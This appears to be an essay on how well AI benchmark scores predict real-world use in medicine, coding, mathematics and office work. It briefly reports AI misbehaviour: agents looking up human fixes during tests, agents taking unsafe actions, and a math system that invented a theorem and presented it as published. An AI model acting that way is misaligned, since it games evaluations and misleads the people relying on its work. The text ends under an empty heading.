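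Another way to make a test more realistic is to use questions in patients' own words, but without a conversation. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors judged four chatbots' replies to 222 questions seeking advice on general medicine, women's health and children's health. They found problems in 21.6% of replies from Anthropic's Claude, the lowest rate, and 43.2% from Meta's Llama 3, the highest. They judged 5% of Claude's replies unsafe, compared with 13% for both GPT-4o and Llama 3. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so these rates may not apply to everyday questions. GPT-4o and Llama 3 were also among the models that did well alone on the Oxford scenarios. A model can identify the conditions that fit a clear description and still give bad advice when a question is vague or rests on a mistaken assumption.

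### A field study in Nairobi

The most encouraging large study of a chatbot model in ordinary care also used GPT-4o, but gave it to clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on a tool called AI Consult at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI on the study. The tool read the clinician's notes during the visit and interrupted only when it found a possible problem. The clinician could then change the plan or ignore the advice.

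The study covered 39,849 patient visits, some handled by clinicians with the tool and some by clinicians without it. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so if 20 in 100 visits had involved a diagnostic error, the tool would have brought that down to about 17. There was no statistically significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. OpenAI has an interest in a good result, and the reviewers, who worked from written records, may have given credit for better notes as well as better care. But the study found the benefit in the clinics' own work, with a large number of real patients.

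Both studies used GPT-4o, so a better model can't explain why only one found a benefit. The Nairobi tool partly avoided both of the losses in the Oxford study. A trained person had already asked the questions and written down the relevant facts, and could tell whether a suggestion made sense. The tool also didn't depend on anyone deciding to consult it. Together, the results suggest that an exam score is a better guide to what a model can do for a clinician than to what it can do for a patient on their own.

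### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The models in both studies date from 2024, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. But more medical knowledge could not have helped the Oxford participants name conditions much better, because the models alone already got 94.9% right. If a new model got 100% and accuracy fell by the same proportion when people used it, the best result for users would rise from 34.5% to about 36%. There was more room for improvement in choosing what to do, where the models alone got only 56.3% right.

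A newer model could help much more by running the conversation better, for example by asking where the pain is before offering an explanation, or by finishing with one clear recommendation instead of a list. Developers can train for this, and current chatbots are quite plausibly better at it. But an exam cannot measure this, and a simulated patient who volunteers everything is a poor test of whether a chatbot asks the right questions. The direct test would be to repeat the Oxford experiment with current models and a control group. Until someone does, higher medical benchmark scores are weak evidence that the gap has closed.

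Some studies now include real patients, but their rules also limit what they can show. *More than Decision Support* (2026) examines how 25 patients used chatbots while receiving medical care. The researchers recruited through Chinese social media and online communities and accepted only people who had used chatbots for health before. The average age was about 25. This group is reasonable for studying how keen users fit a chatbot around their appointments, but older people, who need more medical care, and people who have never used a chatbot would probably run into different problems.

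Google is testing AMIE, a research system that can take a patient's history and interpret test results, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Hassidim and Chou write that the researchers are exploring whether it can collect the history before an appointment and flag urgent symptoms. As in the Oxford study, patients have to explain the problem to the machine, but in Boston a doctor sees them afterwards and can notice what it missed. The test could show whether a newer system is better at getting the facts from patients. Google has also started a national study of AI in remote care with the company Included Health.

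## Coding benchmarks: passing the tests and writing code that gets used

AI is easier to test on software than on medicine, because a computer can check much of the work. Developers write unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one, and coding benchmarks use these tests to grade AI-written code. The tests are quick and cheap to run, but they check only what their writers thought of. The people who maintain a program may still not want code that passes, because they will have to read and change it for years.

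The best-known coding benchmark is SWE-bench, which researchers released in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source projects in the programming language Python, whose code and discussions are public on the website GitHub. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how a task works:

1. Someone reported a problem with one of the projects, known on GitHub as an issue, and a developer fixed it. The fix took the form of a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers review and, if they approve, merge into the official code.
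2. The benchmark's makers restore the code to its state before the fix.
3. An agent receives the old code and the text of the issue, but not the human fix or the tests. It edits the files and submits its changes, called a patch.
4. The grader runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes on the human fix, so it checks whether the patch solves the problem. The other set passes both before and after the human fix, so it checks whether the patch has broken anything else.
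5. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

In one task, the issue reports that a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashes when given the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the test checks that the function now handles it. The bug and the large body of code around it are real, so the task is much closer to a developer's work than an exam question is. The test conditions are less realistic, because the agent gets one attempt and has nobody to ask, and no person looks at its code.

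### What the 2024 clean-up removed

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, but found tasks that looked hard or impossible for any agent to solve. It had 93 experienced developers screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI took the most severe of the three ratings and dropped any task that scored 2 or 3 on either question, along with tasks that had other major problems.

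The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, or about 1,160. It chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could. Its model GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one.

The share removed is so high partly because one objection was enough to remove a task. If the three reviewers had objected independently, each would have needed to object to only about 32% of the tasks for 68% to be removed. OpenAI accepted that the filter was probably too strict because it cared more about being sure of the tasks that stayed.

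One rejected task came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. An agent would first have to work out whether this was a bug or intended. The maintainers had decided to retire the setting, and the test required a warning with the exact wording they had settled on while discussing the fix. The agent couldn't see that discussion, so it would have had to guess the wording.

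That test is faulty by any standard, but unclear requests are a normal part of a developer's job. People who report problems often don't know what the right behaviour would be. Developers find out by asking them or talking to colleagues, and SWE-bench's rules allow neither.

Most tasks flagged for unclear descriptions were also flagged for unfair tests. The two flags add up to 99.4% of tasks, but OpenAI removed only 68.3%, so at least 31.1% must have had both. That is about four in five of the unclear tasks. The overlap makes sense, because if a request has several reasonable readings and the tests accept only one, the tests are unfair too. At most 7.2% of tasks were removed without a serious complaint about their tests.

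OpenAI mostly removed tasks that the existing tests couldn't grade fairly, and keeping them would have rewarded lucky guesses. But it also removed every task whose description even one reviewer found seriously unclear, so a SWE-bench Verified score measures performance on clear requests. The share of unclear requests in the projects themselves is probably below the 38% that reviewers flagged, because the reviewers weren't necessarily experts in the code and may have been puzzled by things a maintainer would understand at once.

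OpenAI checked whether scores had risen because the new benchmark was easier. Most tasks in both versions would take a developer less than an hour, and fewer than 10% of those in the Verified version would take longer. GPT-4o's scores rose within each band of difficulty, which OpenAI took as a sign that it had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones. This check can't settle the question about unclear requests, because reviewers estimated the difficulty of each task on the assumption that nothing was wrong with it. Their estimates therefore leave out the effort of working out what the user meant.

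### Whether maintainers would merge the code

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared automated test results with human judgments. The first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Human maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours on each issue. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points).

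METR's staff then examined one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged that none was fit to merge as is. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules. One didn't implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch usable, about a third of the time the whole job originally took.

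This was a small study of one model, and METR's own staff did the judging. The two projects also have strict standards, which a company's internal tool might not need. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx, and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, on 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from a model.

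The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary between reviewers and occasions. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so that 100% means matching the approval rate of the human patches.

On average, the merge rate was 35 points below the test score before this adjustment and 24 points below it afterwards. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests in about 58% of attempts and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

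The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches passed the tests but didn't solve the reported problem, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of failures changed as models improved. Claude 4 Opus was hardly more likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to have its work merged, but fewer of its failures came from failing the tests and more came from poor code quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality, where OpenAI's GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

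Some features of the study made the models look worse than they would in practice. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments from a reviewer and tries again, and the 47 human patches had already been through that process. METR says it isn't claiming the models were incapable of passing review, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. But it also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the fault it had found in all four passing patches in 2025. The merge rate for a first attempt would presumably have been lower under the projects' usual rules.

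The difference is larger when METR expresses it as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length. METR also found that merge rates were rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The evidence for this was weak, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release.

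In the formula for real-use accuracy, this gap does not come from coverage, because the maintainers judged the same tasks that the tests had marked. Even a benchmark that admitted every kind of issue would have the same problem. The tests only approximate the real goal, and they don't measure qualities such as readability. They also treat all failures alike. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* points out that an agent that makes a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that deletes an entire branch of a project's code.

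### Timing developers with and without AI

Merge rates still don't show whether AI saves developers time. METR tested this in a randomised trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

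Before starting, the developers predicted AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The leading models of the time could solve about 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified without help, so few people would have predicted a slowdown from those scores.

METR took the issues for its first comparison from this trial, partly to find out whether unfinished work explained the slowdown. Unfinished work can only be part of the explanation. METR estimated that the agent's patches, including those that failed the tests, needed 42 minutes of repairs on average, well under the 1.3 hours that the jobs took people. If repairs were the only extra work, starting from the agent's patch would have saved time. But METR made these estimates by comparing the patches with the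 finished human fix, which a developer at work doesn't have. Developers also spend time writing instructions, waiting for the model and reading code that they may throw away.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, in which 47 new developers and 10 from the first trial completed more than 800 tasks. According to *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, METR appears to have calculated the effect by comparing actual task times after adjusting for how long developers expected each task to take without AI. Developers made these estimates before they learned whether they could use AI. The adjustment is a sensible way to deal with tasks of very different lengths.

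| Trial | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both results from the second trial are compatible with no effect, and METR (2026) considers the data an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

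So the trial also left out some tasks, and the participants chose which. They probably held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose that AI shortens the tasks in the trial by 4%, that developers withhold one task in five, and that AI would halve the time for those. If all the tasks are equally long, the true saving is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 13%, more than three times the measured one. Nobody knows the real figures for the missing tasks, and the first trial showed that developers' own impressions are a poor substitute. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying that AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data is "only very weak evidence" of how much.

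### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. In February, OpenAI stopped reporting its models' scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Faulty tests reject good patches, which makes scores too low, and contamination makes scores too high because the model may already have seen the answer.

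To look for faulty tests, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks, although all of them had been kept in the 2024 clean-up. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. To pass one task, for example, a patch must contain a function named get_annotation, a name the agent has no reason to choose. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't describe. A SymPy task describes one bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

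The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If those tasks are impossible to pass without inside knowledge, an agent without it could score at most about 84%, only about three points above 80.9%.

METR's merge study doesn't necessarily contradict this, although its maintainers looked at a few patches that had failed the tests and found a wrongly rejected one for only 1 of 27 issues. METR didn't pick those patches at random, and it asked whether maintainers would merge them, which is a stricter standard than whether they work. A patch that failed an unfair test could therefore still count as correctly rejected if it was too poor to merge.

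OpenAI first suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its engineers thought almost impossible. One task required a setting called edit_only, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the setting had appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the web software involved, a fact from Django's published release notes. Contamination matters more when a test requires an unstated detail, because a model that remembers the detail has a large advantage over one that is merely good at programming.

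For a broader check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task, using up to 15 exchanges to draw out anything they remembered. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points each gained from it. Agents can also look up answers during the test. In METR's 2025 study, the agent found the human developer's fix on GitHub in several runs, which METR discarded.

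OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited the benchmark in the same way and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

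If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of an 80.3% score must come from broken ones. Those points don't necessarily come from cheating or memorised solutions, because some broken tasks have tests that check too little and let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers found that this was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

OpenAI blamed the source of the tasks. People write issues and pull requests for one another, often during a long discussion, and the tests in a pull request are meant to check one particular fix. Tests built from bug reports filed after a model's training would avoid contamination but would still have these faults. The research group Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its results page.

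### The gap in late 2026

METR made the last direct measurement of the gap between passing tests and getting code merged, and found a gap of 24 points for models released up to September 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the benchmark METR used is no longer a good guide to the best ones. The most useful recent evidence comes from agents' success on real work inside AI companies.

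OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents, working without human intervention, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35% over the same seven months. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

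These tasks are much longer than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the gap between 46% and a benchmark score of 80% or more is not meaningful. Agents were still finishing fewer than half of these tasks alone, but their success rate had doubled in seven months. Anthropic has reported a similarly fast change by a different measure. Its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

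Some of OpenAI's improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing tasks for agents, rather than from better agents. The company counts only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and The Rundown AI notes that the mix changed during the year. Suppose researchers at first hand over equal numbers of monitoring tasks, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving-code tasks, where they succeed 25% of the time. The overall success rate is 52%. If researchers learn to hand over three monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, the rate rises to about 66% with the same agents. Choosing tasks well benefits the company, but it isn't evidence of a better agent. The Rundown AI also found that the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report, from September, left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

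One of OpenAI's engineering projects shows how often agents' work gets used, which the company's estimates of task completion don't measure. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) describes a system in which agents look for the causes of slowdowns in ChatGPT. In just over three months, they carried out more than 1,700 investigations and found the cause in over 600, about 400 of which led to a proposed fix. OpenAI eventually put into use about 50 fixes that the agents' suggestions had influenced or matched, including about 15 exactly as the agents had written them.

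That is fewer than 4 in 100 of the proposed fixes. Engineers may have had better uses for their time than some of the other repairs, or may still have been working through them, so it would be unfair to call the rest failures. Finding the cause is also often the hardest part of fixing a slowdown, so a correct diagnosis helps an engineer even if they rewrite the patch. But a benchmark that gave credit for each working patch would be a poor measure of how many patches engineers would adopt.

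Models are also weak in matters of judgement outside coding. METR's latest tests of publicly available models include tasks that a computer can't mark (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, even as performance on checkable tasks kept improving quickly. One likely reason is that developers train models largely by rewarding answers that a computer can verify.

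Agents' code gets used on a large scale when people organise the work around it. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) covers a talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang about the advertising product in ChatGPT, which his team built in six weeks with no human-written code. The engineers managed the agents, set up several layers of tests and isolated environments for them to work in, and reviewed pull requests in batches. An agent in this setup can get feedback and try again, which METR's merge study didn't allow, and it doesn't have to match habits a project's maintainers have built up over many years. Yang also described poor-quality code and unsafe actions by agents, and advised other companies to adopt the approach gradually.

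## Mathematics: problems with known answers and problems nobody had solved

In mathematics, success on tests has carried over to real problems. AI systems first did well on problems with known answers, and about a year later they were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

The first results came from contests. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write pages-long proofs for six problems over two days (Scientific American). In September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems in the International Collegiate Programming Contest finals. The best human team solved 11 and Google's system solved 10, according to the companies' statements in a blog post by Willison (2025).

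People who set math contests solve every problem in advance and choose ones that a talented person can finish in hours. Research mathematicians must first decide that a question is worth asking, and then they often work on it for months without knowing whether they can answer it.

### FrontierMath's hardest tier

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath is closer to research. It has several hundred original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days.

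Each problem has a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can check. This makes grading quick and objective, but a model can get full credit for a right answer even if its reasoning has a gap. Requiring such an answer also excludes most open questions, which ask for a proof of a general statement. As in a contest, someone else has chosen the question and knows the answer.

The hardest FrontierMath problems form Tier 4, which Epoch AI launched in July 2025. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI then raised the best score to 13% with GPT-5 Pro (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), 31% with GPT-5.2 Pro (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*), and 38% with GPT-5.4 Pro (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra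 scored 97.6%.

In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the roughly 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7. If all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, no model could have scored much above 60% on the old version, so some of the later rise probably comes from the repairs. But scores also rose on the revised version. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Astra later scored 97.6%.

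Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's models had seen the answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems that originally counted towards the Tier 4 score, along with their solutions. Epoch AI holds back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on those 20 (55%) than on the 28 (25%), the opposite of what memorisation would produce, though the difference was not statistically significant. Astra's score is stronger evidence against memorisation. It corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that remain after the removals. At least 13 of the 41 must be problems that Epoch AI held back, and Astra missed at most one of them.

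### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

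According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. One of the solutions concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether a single algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians settled the whole-number version in 1970.

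OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported, and repaired 14 others. Many of the proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42%, while the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says that about 45% of the papers came with checkable code.

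The success rate is 372 ÷ 4,000, or about 9%, and about 6% counting only full solutions. Neither figure can be compared directly with 97.6%, because the two tests differ in almost everything except the subject. They used different models. The October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, and OpenAI could have used far more computing on every problem. It did so for at least one important result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which did not come from the standard procedure. The most important difference is the difficulty of the problems. An expert can solve even the hardest FrontierMath problems within days, whereas nobody was known to have solved any of the 4,000.

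The 9% is also valuable because it has a denominator. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) takes its first complaint about earlier AI breakthroughs from a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that companies announce successes and not failures. When OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, Willison (2026) noted that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success.

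### How much depends on which open problems

Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark from unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

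With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68, at a total cost of over $220,000. The Lean requirement probably kept the scores down. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) chose 200 open conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers. They gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol, then passed the unresolved ones to two stronger models in turn. The models produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh instance of the same model checked each one and accepted about 105 of the 125 answers (84%). GPT-5.6 Sol produced 82 of the 125 in the first pass, at a median cost of about a dollar per conjecture.

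| Problems | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4: written for the test, answers known | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| First Proof, October 2026: solved by people but unpublished | GPT-6 Astra | 70% |
| Random conjectures from recent papers | GPT-5.6 Sol and two stronger models | About 52% |
| OpenAI's list of open problems | Unreleased OpenAI model | About 9%, including partial results |
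| The 68 Erdős problems | GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 3% |

The same model, or an early version of it, appears in the first, second and last rows, so differences between models can't explain the spread. "Open" means only that nobody has published a solution. Some conjectures are open because generations of mathematicians have failed to settle them, and others because the people who posed them did so recently and didn't pursue them. So a_out in the formula for real-use accuracy has no single value for open problems. A mathematician who wants help with a side question in a new paper can expect much more from a model than one who brings a famous conjecture.

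### First Proof

First Proof, a project by research mathematicians, uses problems that fall between the two kinds. Its contributors have solved them in their own work but have not published the solutions. The organisers therefore know that a proof exists and roughly how long it is, but no model can have learned it from the literature. Unlike FrontierMath, the project requires written proofs, which experts mark.

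*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the first formal round, held in late May and June. Four AI systems attempted ten problems, each from a different area of mathematics and each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Every system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then judged the anonymised solutions much as they would judge journal submissions, and each solution received at least two reports.

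Most test rules leave out hard cases, but this project also left out some easy ones. Contributors first tried their problems on several leading models, and the organisers dropped two problems because a model had found a shortcut to the answer using existing papers. The scores may therefore understate how well the systems would do on an ordinary sample of such problems.

For seven problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved six of the nine problems it answered. It is a harness (software that calls AI models many times and checks their work) built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

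Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, says in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that the three unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, in subject or in the ideas of the proof, but were not clearly harder than the rest. The solved problems fit this pattern. For example, three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question, and in places they copied his terminology without citing him.

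The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Problem 6 took two mathematicians four to five months, and two systems solved it almost flawlessly. Problem 4, in geometry, took its author about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress. One attempt contained some of his ideas but not the most original one. Another made up a theorem equivalent to the problem, presented it as published, and deduced the answer from it.

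A problem's distance from published work does not explain every failure, though. The human proof of Problem 10 follows a published argument about a related kind of object. Two systems found a workable strategy for the problem but failed to prove the technical steps that make the argument work in the new setting. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team told Castelvecchi that the systems sometimes lacked one unexpected idea and sometimes had the right structure but couldn't complete the details. Three problems are too few to show which kind of failure is more common.

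By October, the pattern had become harder to study because every problem in the next round was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, which had human proofs of up to 12 pages, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Astra's run cost $36 in total. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds, since both the problems and the scoring changed. Even so, because the ten problems were new and no model could have seen them, the results are good evidence that FrontierMath scores reflected an ability that extends beyond that benchmark.

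### Why success carried over

Unlike in medicine, people can check an answer in mathematics without waiting to see what happens to a patient, and a computer can check a proof written in Lean. A low success rate therefore matters less than it does in medicine, where a patient may be worse off if a system skips their case. OpenAI's model failed on about nine in ten of the problems it received, but the failures could be discarded without harm, and it still produced hundreds of new theorems.

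Checking also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that at $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, solving one of their Erdős problems costs about $10,000, a modest sum for an important result. That estimate would be useless if an expert had to read 33 long, plausible proofs to find the correct one. First Proof's referees faced this problem in June, when one system presented a seemingly complete proof of Problem 5 with an error that a non-expert would have struggled to find. In October, the organisers introduced negative marks for wrong answers to encourage systems to submit nothing instead.

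A mathematical problem also usually comes with a complete statement. A well-written conjecture contains or refers to everything that matters, whereas the chatbot users in the Oxford study left out symptoms and software developers often work from incomplete instructions. But Jenne and colleagues found that some of their models' counterexamples relied on loose wording. One model refuted a conjecture with the trivial group, which has a single element. The refutation was correct for the conjecture as written, but it was of little use to the mathematicians who posed it, because they had probably meant to exclude that group.

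Finally, a mathematical answer can be used directly. Using a proof doesn't require persuading a frightened patient, predicting where a pedestrian will step, or dealing with an opponent who adapts. Open problems differ from benchmark problems mainly in being harder, so models can close the gap by improving at the same task.

These conditions explain the success after the fact, and they are not independent. Checkable answers also make a subject easier to train on, so part of the success may come from how much the models were trained on it.

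### The parts of the work that remain unmeasured

All these tests begin with a question that a person has already asked. The project's founding paper, *First Proof* (2026), describes its subject as the final and best-specified stage of research, when the question and the framework are already in place. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do it. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds discovering the right intermediate statements in his own work much harder than proving them. A model that solves an open problem must often find such statements too, so tests measure this skill indirectly, but they don't measure whether the model can find a question that other mathematicians will care about.

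The rules also exclude some kinds of answer. First Proof includes only problems with fairly short human proofs. The Erdős benchmark gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, although mathematicians might consider that enough to close the question for now.

Explanations and citations are easier to assess, and First Proof's referees have found clear weaknesses in both. In October, they judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average marks for exposition. Poor exposition matters because other mathematicians have to understand a proof before they can build on it, and no benchmark score includes the work this takes. A Lean certificate guarantees that the theorem is true, but Bloom still had to work through Astra's disproof of Erdős's first problem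 by hand, and found it easier to understand when recast in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

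## Freelance and professional work: two benchmarks built from real jobs

A computer can check a proof or test a program, but a client has to judge whether a floor plan or a sales forecast is good enough. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 therefore pay people to compare AI systems' work with professionals' work. On GDPval, which covers office tasks from 44 occupations, the best model came close to matching experts. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time.

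### How GDPval works

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they built the benchmark at OpenAI:

1. They took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. In each, they chose the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages, such as lawyers, nurses and financial analysts.
2. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's own finished product.
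3. Other experts reviewed each task, about five times on average, and confirmed that someone in the same occupation could do it with the information supplied.
4. The model receives the request and the files. It can't ask questions or get feedback.
5. Experts in the occupation compare the model's work with the professional's, without labels, and say which is better or call a tie. One comparison takes over an hour.

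The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The published results cover 220 of the 1,320 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at 47.6%. Counting ties as successes makes a model look a little better than it is. If experts called a fifth of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, a model as good as the professionals would score 60% rather than 50%. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also reports wins alone.

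### How the Remote Labor Index works

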